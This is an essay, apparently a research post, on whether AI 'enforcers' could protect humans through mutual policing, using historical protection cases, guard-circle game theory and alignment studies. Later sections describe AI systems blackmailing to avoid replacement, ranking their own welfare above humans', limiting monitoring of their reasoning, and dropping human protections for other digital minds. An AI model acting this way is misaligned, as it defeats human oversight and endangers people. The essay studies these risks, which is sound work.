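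After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up only about 21% of voters, but the two main parties were so evenly matched that Dissenters could decide elections. In elections between 1835 and 1857, the parties' shares of the vote differed by 4 to 16 percentage points. If the gap was 10 points, about a quarter of the Dissenters could reverse the result by switching sides. So governments that cared little about slavery found it safer to continue the campaign than to abandon it.

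Enforcers might protect humans without holding most of the power. If two neutral alliances were evenly matched and each needed the enforcers' support, the enforcers could offer it only on the condition that the alliance respect the human rights floor. They would have to be willing to leave an ally that broke its promise, and they would lose their influence if either alliance became strong enough not to need them.

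Gwee and Tan also studied parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology was the main reason for supporting the patrols. Marginal Revolution takes this as evidence of a sincere attempt to right a wrong. The finding is also compatible with Kaufmann and Pape's less flattering account, because someone can sincerely oppose slavery and still pay to end it because they fear for their own country.

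Kaufmann and Pape go further and suggest that people will bear heavy costs for foreigners only if they think their own society is corrupt. People who think their society is good will want to save its strength to defend it. Some British conservatives opposed abolition for this reason even though they thought slavery was wrong. An AI enforcer could reason the same way and let one breach pass to save its strength for a more important one later, and if it always expected a more important one, it would never act.

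### What the campaign gave away

Britain once put cheaper sugar ahead of its campaign against the slave trade. High duties on foreign sugar had kept most slave-grown sugar out of the country, but they cost consumers more than £5 million a year. In 1846 Parliament decided to equalize the duties on foreign and colonial sugar. Production in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply, and British shoppers were helping to fund the slave trade while British sailors were still dying to stop it. By the late 1840s slavers were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the highest level ever.

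Parliament also paid £20 million to slave owners when it abolished slavery in British colonies in 1833, and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Kaufmann and Pape explain that most abolitionist leaders opposed the payment, but upper-class members of Parliament did not want to set any precedent against private property. That fear of precedent protected slaveholders, though a similar fear might someday protect human landowners from AI systems.

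Rescue did not always bring safety or freedom. The Conversation quotes a naval officer who reported in 1863 that only about 200 of the 540 captives on one seized ship survived the voyage to Sierra Leone. Britain resettled survivors in its own territories instead of taking them home. Samuel Ajayi Crowther, whom the navy freed in 1822 and who later became a bishop, remembered finding himself "in the hands of new conquerors".

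### The League of Nations minority treaties

After the First World War, the victorious powers redrew the map of Eastern Europe and left millions of people as minorities in new or enlarged states. They made these states promise equal treatment, religious freedom and some schooling in minority languages, and the League of Nations was to see that they kept their promises. *The International Protection of Minorities under the League of Nations*, a memorandum that the United Nations published in 1947, describes how a complaint proceeded:

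1. Members of a minority sent a petition to the League.
2. The League's Secretary-General rejected it if it was anonymous, used violent language or asked for secession.
3. The accused government normally had two months to reply.
4. A committee, usually of three members of the League's Council, considered the case in private and tried to reach a friendly settlement with the government. No committee ever heard petitioners in person or sent anyone to investigate.
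5. If this failed, the committee could refer the case to the full Council, which had to decide unanimously.

The accused state sat on the Council for its own case and could use its vote to block any decision against it. The League had some means of detecting breaches and could easily trace them to a government, but it had no sanction, so the Council could only persuade and embarrass.

Shinohara, a scholar at Waseda University, cites a count of 350 petitions by 1930 from the League's own history. The League had rejected half of them, and only 15 had reached the Council.

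Any Council member could get around the veto by taking most of these states to the Permanent Court of International Justice without their consent. Only Germany did so. It brought three cases, all on behalf of Germans in Poland, and withdrew two of them. Other governments did not want to accuse a fellow state, and many thought quiet diplomacy would do more good than a public judgment. The Council's powers were weak, but its members also rarely used their strongest one. A treaty bot with ample powers would be just as ineffective if its owners always preferred good relations with the violator.

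Germany also had its own motives for taking an interest in the treaties. According to the United Nations memorandum, it hoped to regain its lost territory and often encouraged discontent among German minorities abroad. An AI system might similarly take up human complaints to weaken a rival, then lose interest in the humans once it had won.

The treaties also covered too few countries. As Steiner explains in *The Lights that Failed*, the peacemakers rejected proposals to put minority protection into the League's founding Covenant, which could have bound every member. Italy gained territory and minorities from the war without taking on any obligations to protect them, and JTA's *Minorities Need League, Says Peer*, a report from the time, questioned the principle behind this exemption. The states bound by the treaties resented the unequal treatment. In 1934 Poland announced that it would stop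 cooperating with the League's supervision until the same rules applied to everyone. AI enforcers that exempted themselves or their allies from the floor would give other systems the same grievance.

Historians and officials have judged the results differently. The memorandum finds that none of the states bound by the treaties systematically persecuted its minorities, and that on the whole they respected minority rights. It credits this mostly to general political conditions, such as Czechoslovakia's liberal government and the great powers' agreement that minorities deserved fair treatment. *Decline of the International Protection of Minority Rights* is harsher, noting that the League twice asked states outside the treaties to meet the same standards and that this did nothing to stop Fascist Italy or Nazi Germany.

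The harsher verdict carries more weight because protection matters most when conditions are bad. The treaties specifically mentioned Jews in Greece, Lithuania, Poland and Romania. Germany later murdered most of the Jews in Greece, Lithuania and Poland, with the help of collaborators. Germany itself had accepted obligations only in part of Upper Silesia, and only for fifteen years. By 1938–39, petitions to the League had fallen to 4, from 204 in the year to May 1931. Victims may stop complaining because they are safe or because they have given up, so enforcers could not treat a lack of complaints as evidence of safety.

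### The partition of Africa

In the late nineteenth century, no European power could defeat all the others, but this balance did not protect Africans. Such a balance might protect weak groups if each power stopped the others from taking them over. Instead, DW reports, the colonial powers divided up all of Africa except Ethiopia and Liberia within a few years of the Berlin Conference of 1884–85.

The Berlin Conference brought together fourteen states and no African representatives. EBSCO's *Berlin Conference and the Partition of Africa* notes that the scramble for Africa had already begun and that the conference did not formally partition the continent, though people often describe it as the meeting that did. Wikipedia's *Berlin Conference* cites a 2024 study that found it set only the borders of the Congo region. Most of the division happened through bilateral agreements over more than two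 decades. Each power could bargain with whichever rival wanted the same territory, so taking Africa did not require a single conspiracy.

Rivalry may even have sped this up. South African History Online's *Berlin Conference* describes how the race for colonies upset the European balance that the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, had built, so that Germany felt compelled to join in. Each power had reason to claim land before a rival did, and the powers could trade African land to avoid fighting each other. Competing AI systems might treat human land and energy in the same way. A system with no particular wish to take these from humans could still do so to keep a competitor from taking them first.

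World History Encyclopedia's *Berlin Conference 1884-5* notes that many African rulers favoured one European power to keep out another, or used foreign weapons and trade against local enemies. Ethiopia bought European weapons and kept its independence by defeating an Italian army in 1896, but it could do this only because it had an army of its own. Humans who no longer had any military strength could not use rivalry between AI systems in that way.

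Britain was one of the main colonizers of Africa, only a few decades after it had fought the slave trade along the continent's western coast. Kaufmann and Pape mention that Britain's West African naval stations had been of little use except for catching slavers, but arguably became useful in the 1880s as coaling stations and ways into the interior. They add that nobody could have foreseen this when the campaign began. A protector can sincerely defend people from one kind of harm and later inflict another, using the bases it built to protect them. AI enforcers would need to endorse every right in the floor, because endorsing only the ban on slavery would leave them free to violate the others.

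*The case for AI property rights* offers a more hopeful reading of colonial history. Assadi argues that stronger groups have robbed weaker ones mostly when the two did not share a legal system, and that they rarely took everything. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948. The worst case Assadi considers is Tasmania, where the technological gap was enormous and Europeans had no authorities to negotiate with. Humans and AI systems that had lived under the same law for years would be in a better position.

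The Cherokee are a harder case for this view, because they had treaties with the United States government and had taken up modern farming, as it had encouraged. In the 1830s the government took their land anyway. Assadi blames racist ideology and a lack of police to keep settlers out, and argues that taking the land hurt Americans, because other tribes became less willing to trust their offers. This loss of trust came too late to help the Cherokee. A promise from the stronger side does little to protect the weaker one if the stronger side can't or won't restrain its own members. Under mutual policing, enforcers have the job of restraining them.

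### Laws that protect animals

Animals depend on protectors even more, as they cannot petition anyone, testify or organize a revolt. The law protects them only because some people impose limits on others. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) describes two periods of growing concern for animals in the West. The first, in the nineteenth century, brought new campaign groups and legal protections. The second began in the 1970s with philosophers such as Peter Singer.

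Britain's Parliament banned cruelty to horses, cattle and sheep in 1822. Two years later, campaigners founded a society that sent out inspectors and took offenders to court. The animals could offer the campaigners nothing in return. The protection has lasted two centuries mainly because some people care about the animals, which is encouraging for a plan that relies on digital minds endorsing protections for humans.

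The content of the protection is much less encouraging. Cruelty laws typically forbid "unnecessary" suffering, and in practice a great deal of the suffering caused by producing meat or testing drugs can count as necessary. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, almost all of them legally. Many people who support cruelty laws also eat the meat, so the protectors benefit from most of the harm.

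An AI system could care about humans in this limited way. It might punish another system for tormenting people for no reason, but let it clear a city to build a power station that a billion digital minds needed. That system would not endorse the floor, since a floor rules out weighing human lives against other gains. But it might be hard to tell apart from a system that did, until harming humans brought a large enough benefit.

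### Comparing the cases

| Case | Did the protectors endorse the protection? | How strong were they? | Did they trade it away? | What happened to the weak group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic slave trade | A committed minority did, and governments wanted its votes | Far stronger than Brazil or Portugal, but wary of France and the United States | In part, for cheaper sugar and better relations with France | The trade ended after sixty years and millions of victims |
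| Minority treaties | Partly, but they cared more about peace between states | Far stronger than most of the bound states, but unwilling to use force | Often, for good relations with governments | Mostly tolerable treatment at first, then no protection from Nazi Germany |
| Partition of Africa | No power acted as a protector of African independence | Roughly balanced against each other, and far stronger than most African states | They traded the land itself | Almost all lost their independence |
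| Animal protection | Some people do, within limits | States are far stronger than any farm or laboratory | Yes, mainly for food and research | Less cruelty for some, and slaughter on a vast scale |

In every case, someone was strong enough to do more for the weak group than they did. The cases are therefore mainly evidence about whether strong parties are willing to protect weak ones, and provide little evidence about whether enforcers could defeat equally strong violators. Even the Royal Navy, the strongest in the world, used force mostly against countries that could not fight back.

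These cases differ from mutual policing in some ways that make them too hopeful a guide to it. Abolitionists belonged to the same species as the people they wanted to free. Crowther could learn English, write about his capture and become a bishop in his rescuers' church. Minorities in Poland were citizens under Polish law, and some had a neighbouring state to speak for them. Humans protected by AI enforcers would have no outside state of their own to appeal to, and the enforcers would not have had human bodies or childhoods.

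Other differences favour humans. Humans can bargain with AI systems while humans still have power, and can object if an enforcer starts to treat human deaths as necessary. Animals never negotiated with the people who now rule them. Developers can also try to design what an enforcer cares about, whereas nobody designed the British electorate to care about slavery. *The History of AI Rights Research* reports that most writing on the moral claims of AI discusses the precedent of animals, but that authors disagree about whether it helps. That writing is about whether people will extend protection to AI systems, and people's record with animals is weaker evidence about what AI systems would do for people.

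Four cases picked to illustrate a question also cannot show how often strong parties protect weak ones. Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain's campaign because it was the most extreme example they could find, and they know of no other that clearly meets their definition of costly moral action. They contrast it with the United States' withdrawal from Somalia after eighteen soldiers died. A fair estimate would have to include the many times a strong party could have helped but did nothing, which are much harder to count.

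The cases can still disprove general claims. Britain's sixty-year effort to suppress the slave trade is evidence against the claim that strong parties never make large sacrifices to protect outsiders, and the partition of Africa is evidence that a balance of power is not always enough to protect the weak.

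## Whether mutual policing depends on endorsement again

Britain's campaign against the slave trade lasted sixty years because a committed minority made it risky for governments to abandon it. AI enforcers may also need a core group that values human rights in themselves. Mutual policing would then still depend on the values of AI systems, which is what people hoped to avoid by adopting it.

### The argument for dependence

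The case that the scheme cannot escape this reliance has five steps:

1. An enforcer acts against a breach only if something moves it to act.
2. Three things could move it: endorsement of the human rights floor, self-interest, or fear of what further enforcers will do if it shirks.
3. Self-interest protects humans only under certain conditions, such as AI systems fearing for their own property when someone seizes a human's.
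4. Further enforcers inspire fear only if something moves them to act, and they have the same three possible motives.
5. So where those conditions fail, mutual policing works only if some AI systems endorse the floor.

The obvious additions to this list of motives are either versions of the same three or raise the same problem. For example, an enforcer might police others because humans told it to. If it obeys because humans could shut it down, its motive is fear, which disappears when humans lose that power. If it obeys because it values obedience, humans depend on that value instead of endorsement, and they also depend on nobody else learning to give the orders.

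Habit is harder to classify. Training might give a system a strong disposition to protect humans without anything we would call a reason for doing so. But a disposition that withstands bribes, threats and clever arguments serves the same purpose as endorsement, and it would be just as hard to instill and verify.

The step about further enforcers is more open to challenge. Even if every enforcer needs another to check it, a limited number of enforcers could check each other, so the series need not be endless.

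### Guards that watch one another

*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz 2007), a Nobel lecture in economics, begins with two ancient answers to this problem. The Roman poet Juvenal thought it useless to put guards on an unfaithful wife because nobody could trust the guards. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Juvenal's view seems to require a second set of guards to watch the first, a third to watch the second, and so on without end.

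Hurwicz thought that real societies escape this regress in several ways. Some rules need no guard. Tyre spikes, for example, can enforce a ban on leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Elections also help, because voters can remove supervisors who ignore police corruption, which makes the people whom the police protect the highest guardians as well. Humans could play the same role for AI enforcers as long as they could replace them. But mutual policing is meant for a time when humans no longer can, and by then digital minds could probably redesign any enforcement device that humans had left behind.

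Self-interest can sometimes motivate policing too. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials caught them in a sting. The sting advanced the officials' careers, so they did not have to be honest by nature to carry it out. But exposing corruption advances a career only where someone with power rewards it. An AI system that exposed a corrupt enforcer would gain nothing if the other powerful systems did not care whether anyone enforced the floor.

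Hurwicz's answer to the endless series is a circle of three guards. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Nobody stands above them, and the circle works if being watched makes the guards behave. That is far from certain, because a guard watched by someone lazy has little to fear.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Each guard's job includes punishing the guard it watches for neglect. Suppose a guard loses 1 unit by doing its job and 10 units if it is punished for neglecting it. A guard will then work if it thinks the chance of punishment for neglect is above 10%. If all three guards expect the others to work, they all will, but if they expect the others to neglect their jobs, none will work or punish the others, and the expectation proves correct. Either state can last, and nothing inside the circle determines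 which one the guards end up in.

A circle held together by fear can also enforce a bad rule as well as a good one. The same three guards could share out the treasure and punish any of them that tried to give it back. Humans might start a circle of AI enforcers off enforcing the right rule while they still had the power to do so. But if a shock later convinced the enforcers that the others had stopped caring, fear alone would not bring the old rule back. Axelrod's simulated agents punished each other only out of fear, and in longer runs their norm usually collapsed.

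One committed guard changes this, because if guard 3 always punishes neglect, whatever the others do, then guard 2 has to watch guard 1, and guard 1 has to protect the treasure. The same holds for a ring of a hundred guards, since each will do their duty as long as the chance of being punished for neglect is above 10%. Hurwicz calls people like guard 3 "intervenors", meaning people who sympathize with the rules and have the power or standing to make others follow them. He suspected they were rare but was sure they existed, and pointed out that Glaucon had assumed every guardian was one.

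The committed guard still has to be strong enough. If guards 1 and 2 steal a treasure worth 30 and split it evenly, guard 2 comes out 5 ahead even after guard 3 punishes it. The two could also join forces and overpower guard 3. A circle of guards can end the regress without a final guardian, and a few endorsers can motivate many systems that care nothing for humans. But without any endorsers, the circle cannot restore itself or choose the right rule.

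### When only some systems have to endorse

Defenders of mutual policing can accept all this and reply that needing some endorsers is much better than needing every AI system to be one. Take ten equally strong systems, six of which must endorse the floor for the enforcers to have a majority. If each endorses it with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is only about 3%. The chance that at least six do is

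P(6 or more) = Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 85%

where the sum runs from *k* = 6 to *k* = 10, and C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* systems out of ten. If all ten share one fate, so that either all of them endorse the floor or none does, the chance is 70%.

At a probability of 0.4, the order reverses. Ten independent systems produce at least six endorsers only about 17% of the time, while ten systems that either all endorse or all decline do so 40% of the time. Independence makes the result more predictable, which is good if a majority typically endorses and bad if only a minority does. The two arrangements are equally likely to produce the required six endorsers at a probability of about 0.58.

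In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who cannot get one AI to do good work are unlikely to succeed by adding more. On these figures, they are right if each system has a 0.4 probability of endorsing the floor, but wrong if the probability is 0.7. Their disagreement with supporters of mutual policing is therefore partly about how high this probability is, since adding systems can help only if it is already high enough.

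The number of endorsers needed also matters. If strong defences mean that enforcers need more than 1.5 times their opponents' strength, six against four is not enough, and they need seven. If each of ten independent systems has a 0.7 probability of endorsing, at least seven will endorse only 65% of the time, which is worse than the 70% chance when either all ten endorse or none do. If most of the non-endorsers are neutral and will join the stronger side, four endorsers might be enough. Independent systems then succeed 62% of the time even when each has only a 0.4 probability of endorsing.

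Some failures are also worse than others. If each system has a 0.4 chance of endorsing the floor, ten systems that either all endorse it or all don't have a 60% chance of including no endorser, compared with less than 1% for ten independent systems. Three or four endorsers could not impose the floor on six determined opponents, but they could still give warnings, support whichever rival alliance protected humans, or act as the committed guards in a circle. A developer that cared about avoiding the worst outcomes might reasonably prefer independence even at poor odds.

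### Systems that learn from the same training

Real AI systems fall somewhere between independence and a single shared fate. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how far language models' mistakes overlap. Ten copies of a small model bet against each other on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between any two copies' errors was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

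*N*ₑ = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* the correlation. Ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies were worth hardly any more.

Much of the overlap came from preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. Begin and colleagues compared models from one family before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. Mixing models from different families lowered the correlation more than anything else they tried, but only to about 0.40.

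Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for endorsement of human rights. The following table uses these two correlations as stand-ins to show how much correlation would matter. Each entry is the chance that at least six of the ten systems endorse the floor, assuming that with probability *ρ* a single cause gives all ten systems the same outcome, and that otherwise their outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, the correlation between any two systems is *ρ*.

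| Chance that each system endorses | Independent | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.7 | One shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 79% | 74% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 63% | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 43% | 46% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 26% | 33% | 40% |

The result depends far more on each system's chance (down a column) than on how independent the systems are (across a row). Ten systems that all succeed or fail together at 0.7 do better than ten independent ones at 0.6. A training method that made endorsement more likely would therefore be worth using even if every developer adopted it and their systems became more alike. Begin and colleagues found a similar trade-off for accuracy, in which the training that raised the larger model's correlation also raised its score from 68% to 78%.

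Using different companies' models may not add much independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although the models may already have seen some of the answers in training. The paper suggests that overlapping training data and similar feedback from human raters could explain this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more capable models tend to make similar mistakes, even across companies and designs. If values follow the same pattern, the most capable systems would be both the strongest enforcers and the most likely to fail together.

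Factual mistakes are an imperfect guide to values, though. Two models can get the same question wrong because the misconception is common online, which doesn't show whether they care what happens to people. There is a little evidence on values themselves: *Institutional AI* summarizes research in which models clustered around neutral ethical positions, which suggests that their moral reasoning has a common foundation. Developers could try to create more variety by teaching human rights in different ways, for example through religious traditions in one model and legal history in another. The systems might then endorse the same floor for different reasons, so that an argument that defeated one reason would not defeat the others.

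### A commitment narrower than human values

A second reply is that enforcers need to endorse very little. An enforcer has to care only that nobody kills, tortures, enslaves or starves a human, and people of very different beliefs can agree on that list. A system that had to share all human values would need much more, because philosophers disagree about almost everything that makes a life go well, and the system would need an answer to most of those disputes.

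This is a real advantage. If the chance of instilling full human values were 0.4 and the chance of instilling the shorter commitment were 0.7, switching to the shorter commitment would raise the scheme's chance of success from 17% to 85% on the figures above. But the scheme would still depend on endorsement, and the reply is only about how difficult endorsement is to achieve.

A short list may also be harder to instil than to write down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model could avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer. Showing the model about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas cut the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

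The researchers also tried training the model on conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. These conversations were very different from the test, in which the model itself faced temptation, but they matched the best results from the imitation dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did better on a broader set of checks, where training on imitation dilemmas had helped less. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrating good behaviour is often not enough, and that a model does better when it learns why the behaviour is good.

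An enforcer trained only on examples of stopping massacres might fail to recognize a slow famine, or a campaign that persuades people to give up their freedom. To recognize these, it would need to understand what the human rights floor is for. But a system that understands why starving a person is wrong is already close to caring about people in general, so instilling a commitment only to the floor may save less effort than expected.

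The same behaviour can also come from different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave them identical training in good conduct. Models that had read different documents could end up with different values. From the same ten thousand rescues, one enforcer could learn that human lives matter and another that its job is to win fights with rival AI systems. They would act alike until a rescue involved no fight.

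Very narrow values can also have strange results. A system that wanted only to minimize breaches of the floor would find its job easier with fewer humans to protect. It might encourage people to have no children, using honest arguments and generous payments, and humanity could die out without anyone's rights being violated. An enforcer that treated the floor as a limit on how AI systems may behave, and otherwise wanted people to flourish, would not prefer fewer humans. It would be safer, but its values would be broader than the floor.

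### Mixed motives

Few people enforce rules from pure principle. A police officer may believe in the law, want a pension and worry about the inspector, and the three together can be enough when none would be alone. Enforcers could be similar, which gives a third reply to the argument for dependence. Let *e* be the value an enforcer places on the floor in a particular case, *s* what it gains for itself by preventing a breach, and *f* what it expects other enforcers to make it lose if it shirks. If acting costs *C* and the violator offers a bribe *b*, the enforcer will act when

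*e* + *s* + *f* > *C* + *b*

Suppose, as in the earlier bribery example, that an enforcer loses 2 by acting and is offered a bribe of 10 not to. With no other motive, it would have to value the floor at more than 12 to act. If it also gains 4 by avoiding a dangerous precedent and expects to lose 4 if it shirks, it only needs to value the floor at more than 4. A modest level of endorsement would then be enough, and developers might find that much easier to instil.

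The other motives can vanish together, so the scheme can collapse even if nobody's values change. Suppose each enforcer values the floor at 5 and its motives add up to 13, enough to resist the bribe. If AI systems then come to see robbing humans as a special case that sets no precedent for robbing each other, the 4 units of self-interest disappear and the total drops to 9. Every enforcer would now take the bribe. Since nobody is left to punish shirking, the fear of punishment disappears too, and the total drops to 5. A bribe of just over 3 units would then be enough to win over each enforcer.

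A core of enforcers that treat the floor as a constraint could prevent this, because bribes don't affect what they do. If this core could make shirkers expect to lose more than 7 units, the others would stay loyal even with no self-interest. Protestant Dissenters had a similar effect on British governments.

With mixed motives, the scheme therefore needs fewer fully committed enforcers. It might seem to need none in good times, but it still needs some in bad times. Together, the three replies show that mutual policing can succeed with far less endorsement than a plan that requires every AI system to value human rights. The argument for dependence still holds in a weaker form, because where self-interest doesn't work, enough strong systems must care about humans for their own sake and keep doing so.

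### An enforcer that comes to rank its own kind higher

An enforcer might endorse the floor at first and later change its mind. For example, it could come to believe that digital minds have a higher moral status than humans. Philosophers have not ruled out this view, and a system that thinks faster and longer than any of them may decide that it is true.

Whether an enforcer keeps protecting the floor depends largely on why it valued the floor. If it protects humans because it believes that all persons are equal, it loses that reason when it stops believing this. Strictly speaking, such a system never endorsed a floor that no rival claim may override, but humans could not easily have known, because until the belief changes it behaves just like a system whose commitment is unconditional.

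Other reasons do not depend on equality. Bostrom and Shulman point out that on many moral theories, people owe more to their family and friends than to strangers of the same status, and have reasons to keep promises whatever the consequences. An enforcer could regard humans as its makers, or as people it has made promises to, and keep protecting them even after concluding that other minds matter more. Bostrom and Shulman also cite the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, who held that a relationship with higher beings can itself raise a being's status, as it may do for pets. On that view, the enforcer's attachment to humans would help give them a strong claim.

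These reasons have limits in ordinary morality. Most people think a parent may feed their own child before a stranger's, but not that the parent may take food from a thousand starving children to do it. If a billion digital minds of higher status needed the electricity that kept a city alive, loyalty and promises might seem too weak to justify leaving it with the city. Enforcers would therefore be most likely to stop endorsing the floor early on, while maintaining it still takes a large share of resources.

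Making the enforcers selfless would not help here. One commenter on a study of AI self-image proposed building systems that have no interests of their own and would decline moral status if offered it. Such an enforcer would not betray humans to improve its own position, but it might betray them for the sake of other digital minds. A system that weighed everyone's welfare impartially would be especially easy to persuade that a super-beneficiary should have the electricity.

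That study, *Consciousness Cluster*, is one of the few experiments on the effects of changing a model's view of itself. The researchers took GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that denies being conscious, and trained it on 600 short examples to say that it was conscious and had feelings while still calling itself an AI. They then questioned it on 20 subjects that the examples had not mentioned. The model said that it deserved moral consideration, wanted more independence, felt sad about being shut down and did not want anyone to monitor its thoughts. When a user invited it to help with a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring.

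This result is partly reassuring for mutual policing. The model stayed helpful, did not sabotage tasks it disliked, and more often expressed empathy towards humans. In one of ten settings it sometimes said it wanted unlimited autonomy, but only so that it could go on helping users. But a small change in what the model said about itself also changed many opinions that nobody had trained. Merely instructing the original model to act as if it were conscious had a much stronger effect. An enforcer could meet similar suggestions every day in the arguments of the systems it polices.

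The study does not settle whether endorsement would last if a mind believed itself superior, because a mind can think it is conscious without thinking it outranks anyone. Some older models already seemed to rank themselves above people, at least when researchers inferred their values from many small choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of an average middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI agents above that of some humans. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) found that ten models ranked values such as honesty or care differently depending on whether a human or an AI was affected, but that the gap was generally smaller in more capable models. Newer models have long since replaced the ones in both studies, and a model may not act on the preferences it gives in a questionnaire. Still, the studies show that a developer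 can produce such a ranking without intending to.

One way to make a commitment more durable, which Bostrom and Shulman suggest, is to let a digital mind's earlier saved states review later changes to its mind and veto them. A copy of an enforcer saved before it encountered the theory of higher status could judge whether the later version still protected humans properly. But the copy would have to evaluate a mind that had thought for much longer, and might find its arguments convincing for the same reasons the later version did. The copy could also block real moral progress, such as a new concern for beings the original enforcer had ignored. Limiting the veto to changes that affect the floor would reduce that risk.

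Enforcers might also defend their own values without outside help. *Institutional AI* summarizes evidence that larger models are more opposed to having their values changed. This opposition would help preserve endorsement if developers had instilled it, but would make a failure to instill it harder to correct.

### Checking that endorsement is there

Developers therefore have to instil endorsement, preserve it, and know which of their systems have it. Evidence from 2026 is more encouraging about instilling endorsement than about knowing which systems have it. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and stories about AI characters behaving admirably. None of the stories was about blackmail, but the rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65% to 19%. The benefits also lasted through later training by trial and error, which might have eroded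 them.

They found, however, that a model answered differently when asked what Claude believed than when asked what it believed itself. This difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier model also misbehaved much more in a fictional dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its good conduct seemed to depend partly on playing a character, which it could stop doing. An enforcer with this weakness might protect humans while it thought of itself as their appointed guardian, but stop when it began to think of itself as a digital mind like any other.

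Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on cases like those in a test makes the test worse at detecting problems without removing many of them. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in their fictional dilemmas, but they say their methods cannot rule out situations in which it would choose to do something catastrophic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) likewise judged most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

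Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out how. A capable enforcer could decide to spare a violator without writing the decision down. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity. If these methods could distinguish a system that values human life from one that only knows what such a system would say, they would help mutual policing more than almost any improvement in the enforcers' weapons or numbers.

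A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each new system has a 0.4 chance of endorsing the floor, and developers test every system and put only those that pass into service. If 90% of endorsers pass, the chance that a system in service really is an endorser depends on how many non-endorsers pass as well:

| Non-endorsers that pass | Chance that a system in service endorses | Chance of at least six endorsers in ten |
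|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 79% |
| 60% | 50% | 38% |
| 90% | 40% | 17% |

A test that catches most non-endorsers turns a scheme that would probably fail into one that would probably succeed, even if training does not improve. But the figures assume that test results are independent, and a trick that fools the test once may fool it repeatedly. Non-endorsers also have a strong reason to learn to pass, and the more capable they become, the closer the scheme comes to the bottom row. Humans can reject a failing system only while they still decide which systems to deploy, so they would have to finish most of the testing before the enforcers took over protecting them.

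## Whether people protected by AI enforcers still hold rights

Even if the testing worked, enough strong systems endorsed the human rights floor, and nobody breached it for a thousand years, humans would be safe only because the enforcers kept choosing to protect them. It is debatable whether those humans would hold rights or merely enjoy the favour of more powerful minds.

### The slave of a kindly master

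The philosopher Philip Pettit traces his account of freedom to ancient Rome. He told the online magazine Persuasion that the Romans thought being free meant having no master, and that they illustrated this with a slave whose master is kind. The slave can do almost anything, but only until the master changes their mind. Pettit writes in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that such a slave is unfree "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them".

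Pettit calls this domination. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect people's interests as they see them. A tax need not be arbitrary if taxpayers can contest it and vote the government out.

Robert Sparrow applies this account to AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He argues that a superintelligence would dominate humans however much it cared about them, because nothing except its own wishes would stop it from harming them. People could not overthrow a superintelligence the way citizens can ultimately overthrow a government. Sparrow expects that people would try to please it, as pets please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

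According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roman republicans distinguished domination by private parties from domination by the state. Mutual policing would protect humans from private domination by restraining violators, but it would give the enforcers something like the power of an unaccountable state.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God, who could interfere in people's lives without their control, so anyone who accepts it should hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks the mistake is to want complete freedom. He imagines future humans who, decadent and fearful, decide to destroy every alien civilization that might threaten them. An AI that could never act against human interests would let them do it, whereas an AI that dominated them could stop them. Luck therefore prefers "optimal" freedom, the most freedom people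 can have under a power that interferes only when it is right to do so.

The example makes a good case for stopping humans from harming others, which any decent police force does. It shows that domination can be worth accepting, but people who accept it still depend on the dominator's judgement. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator.

### Rights that people can claim

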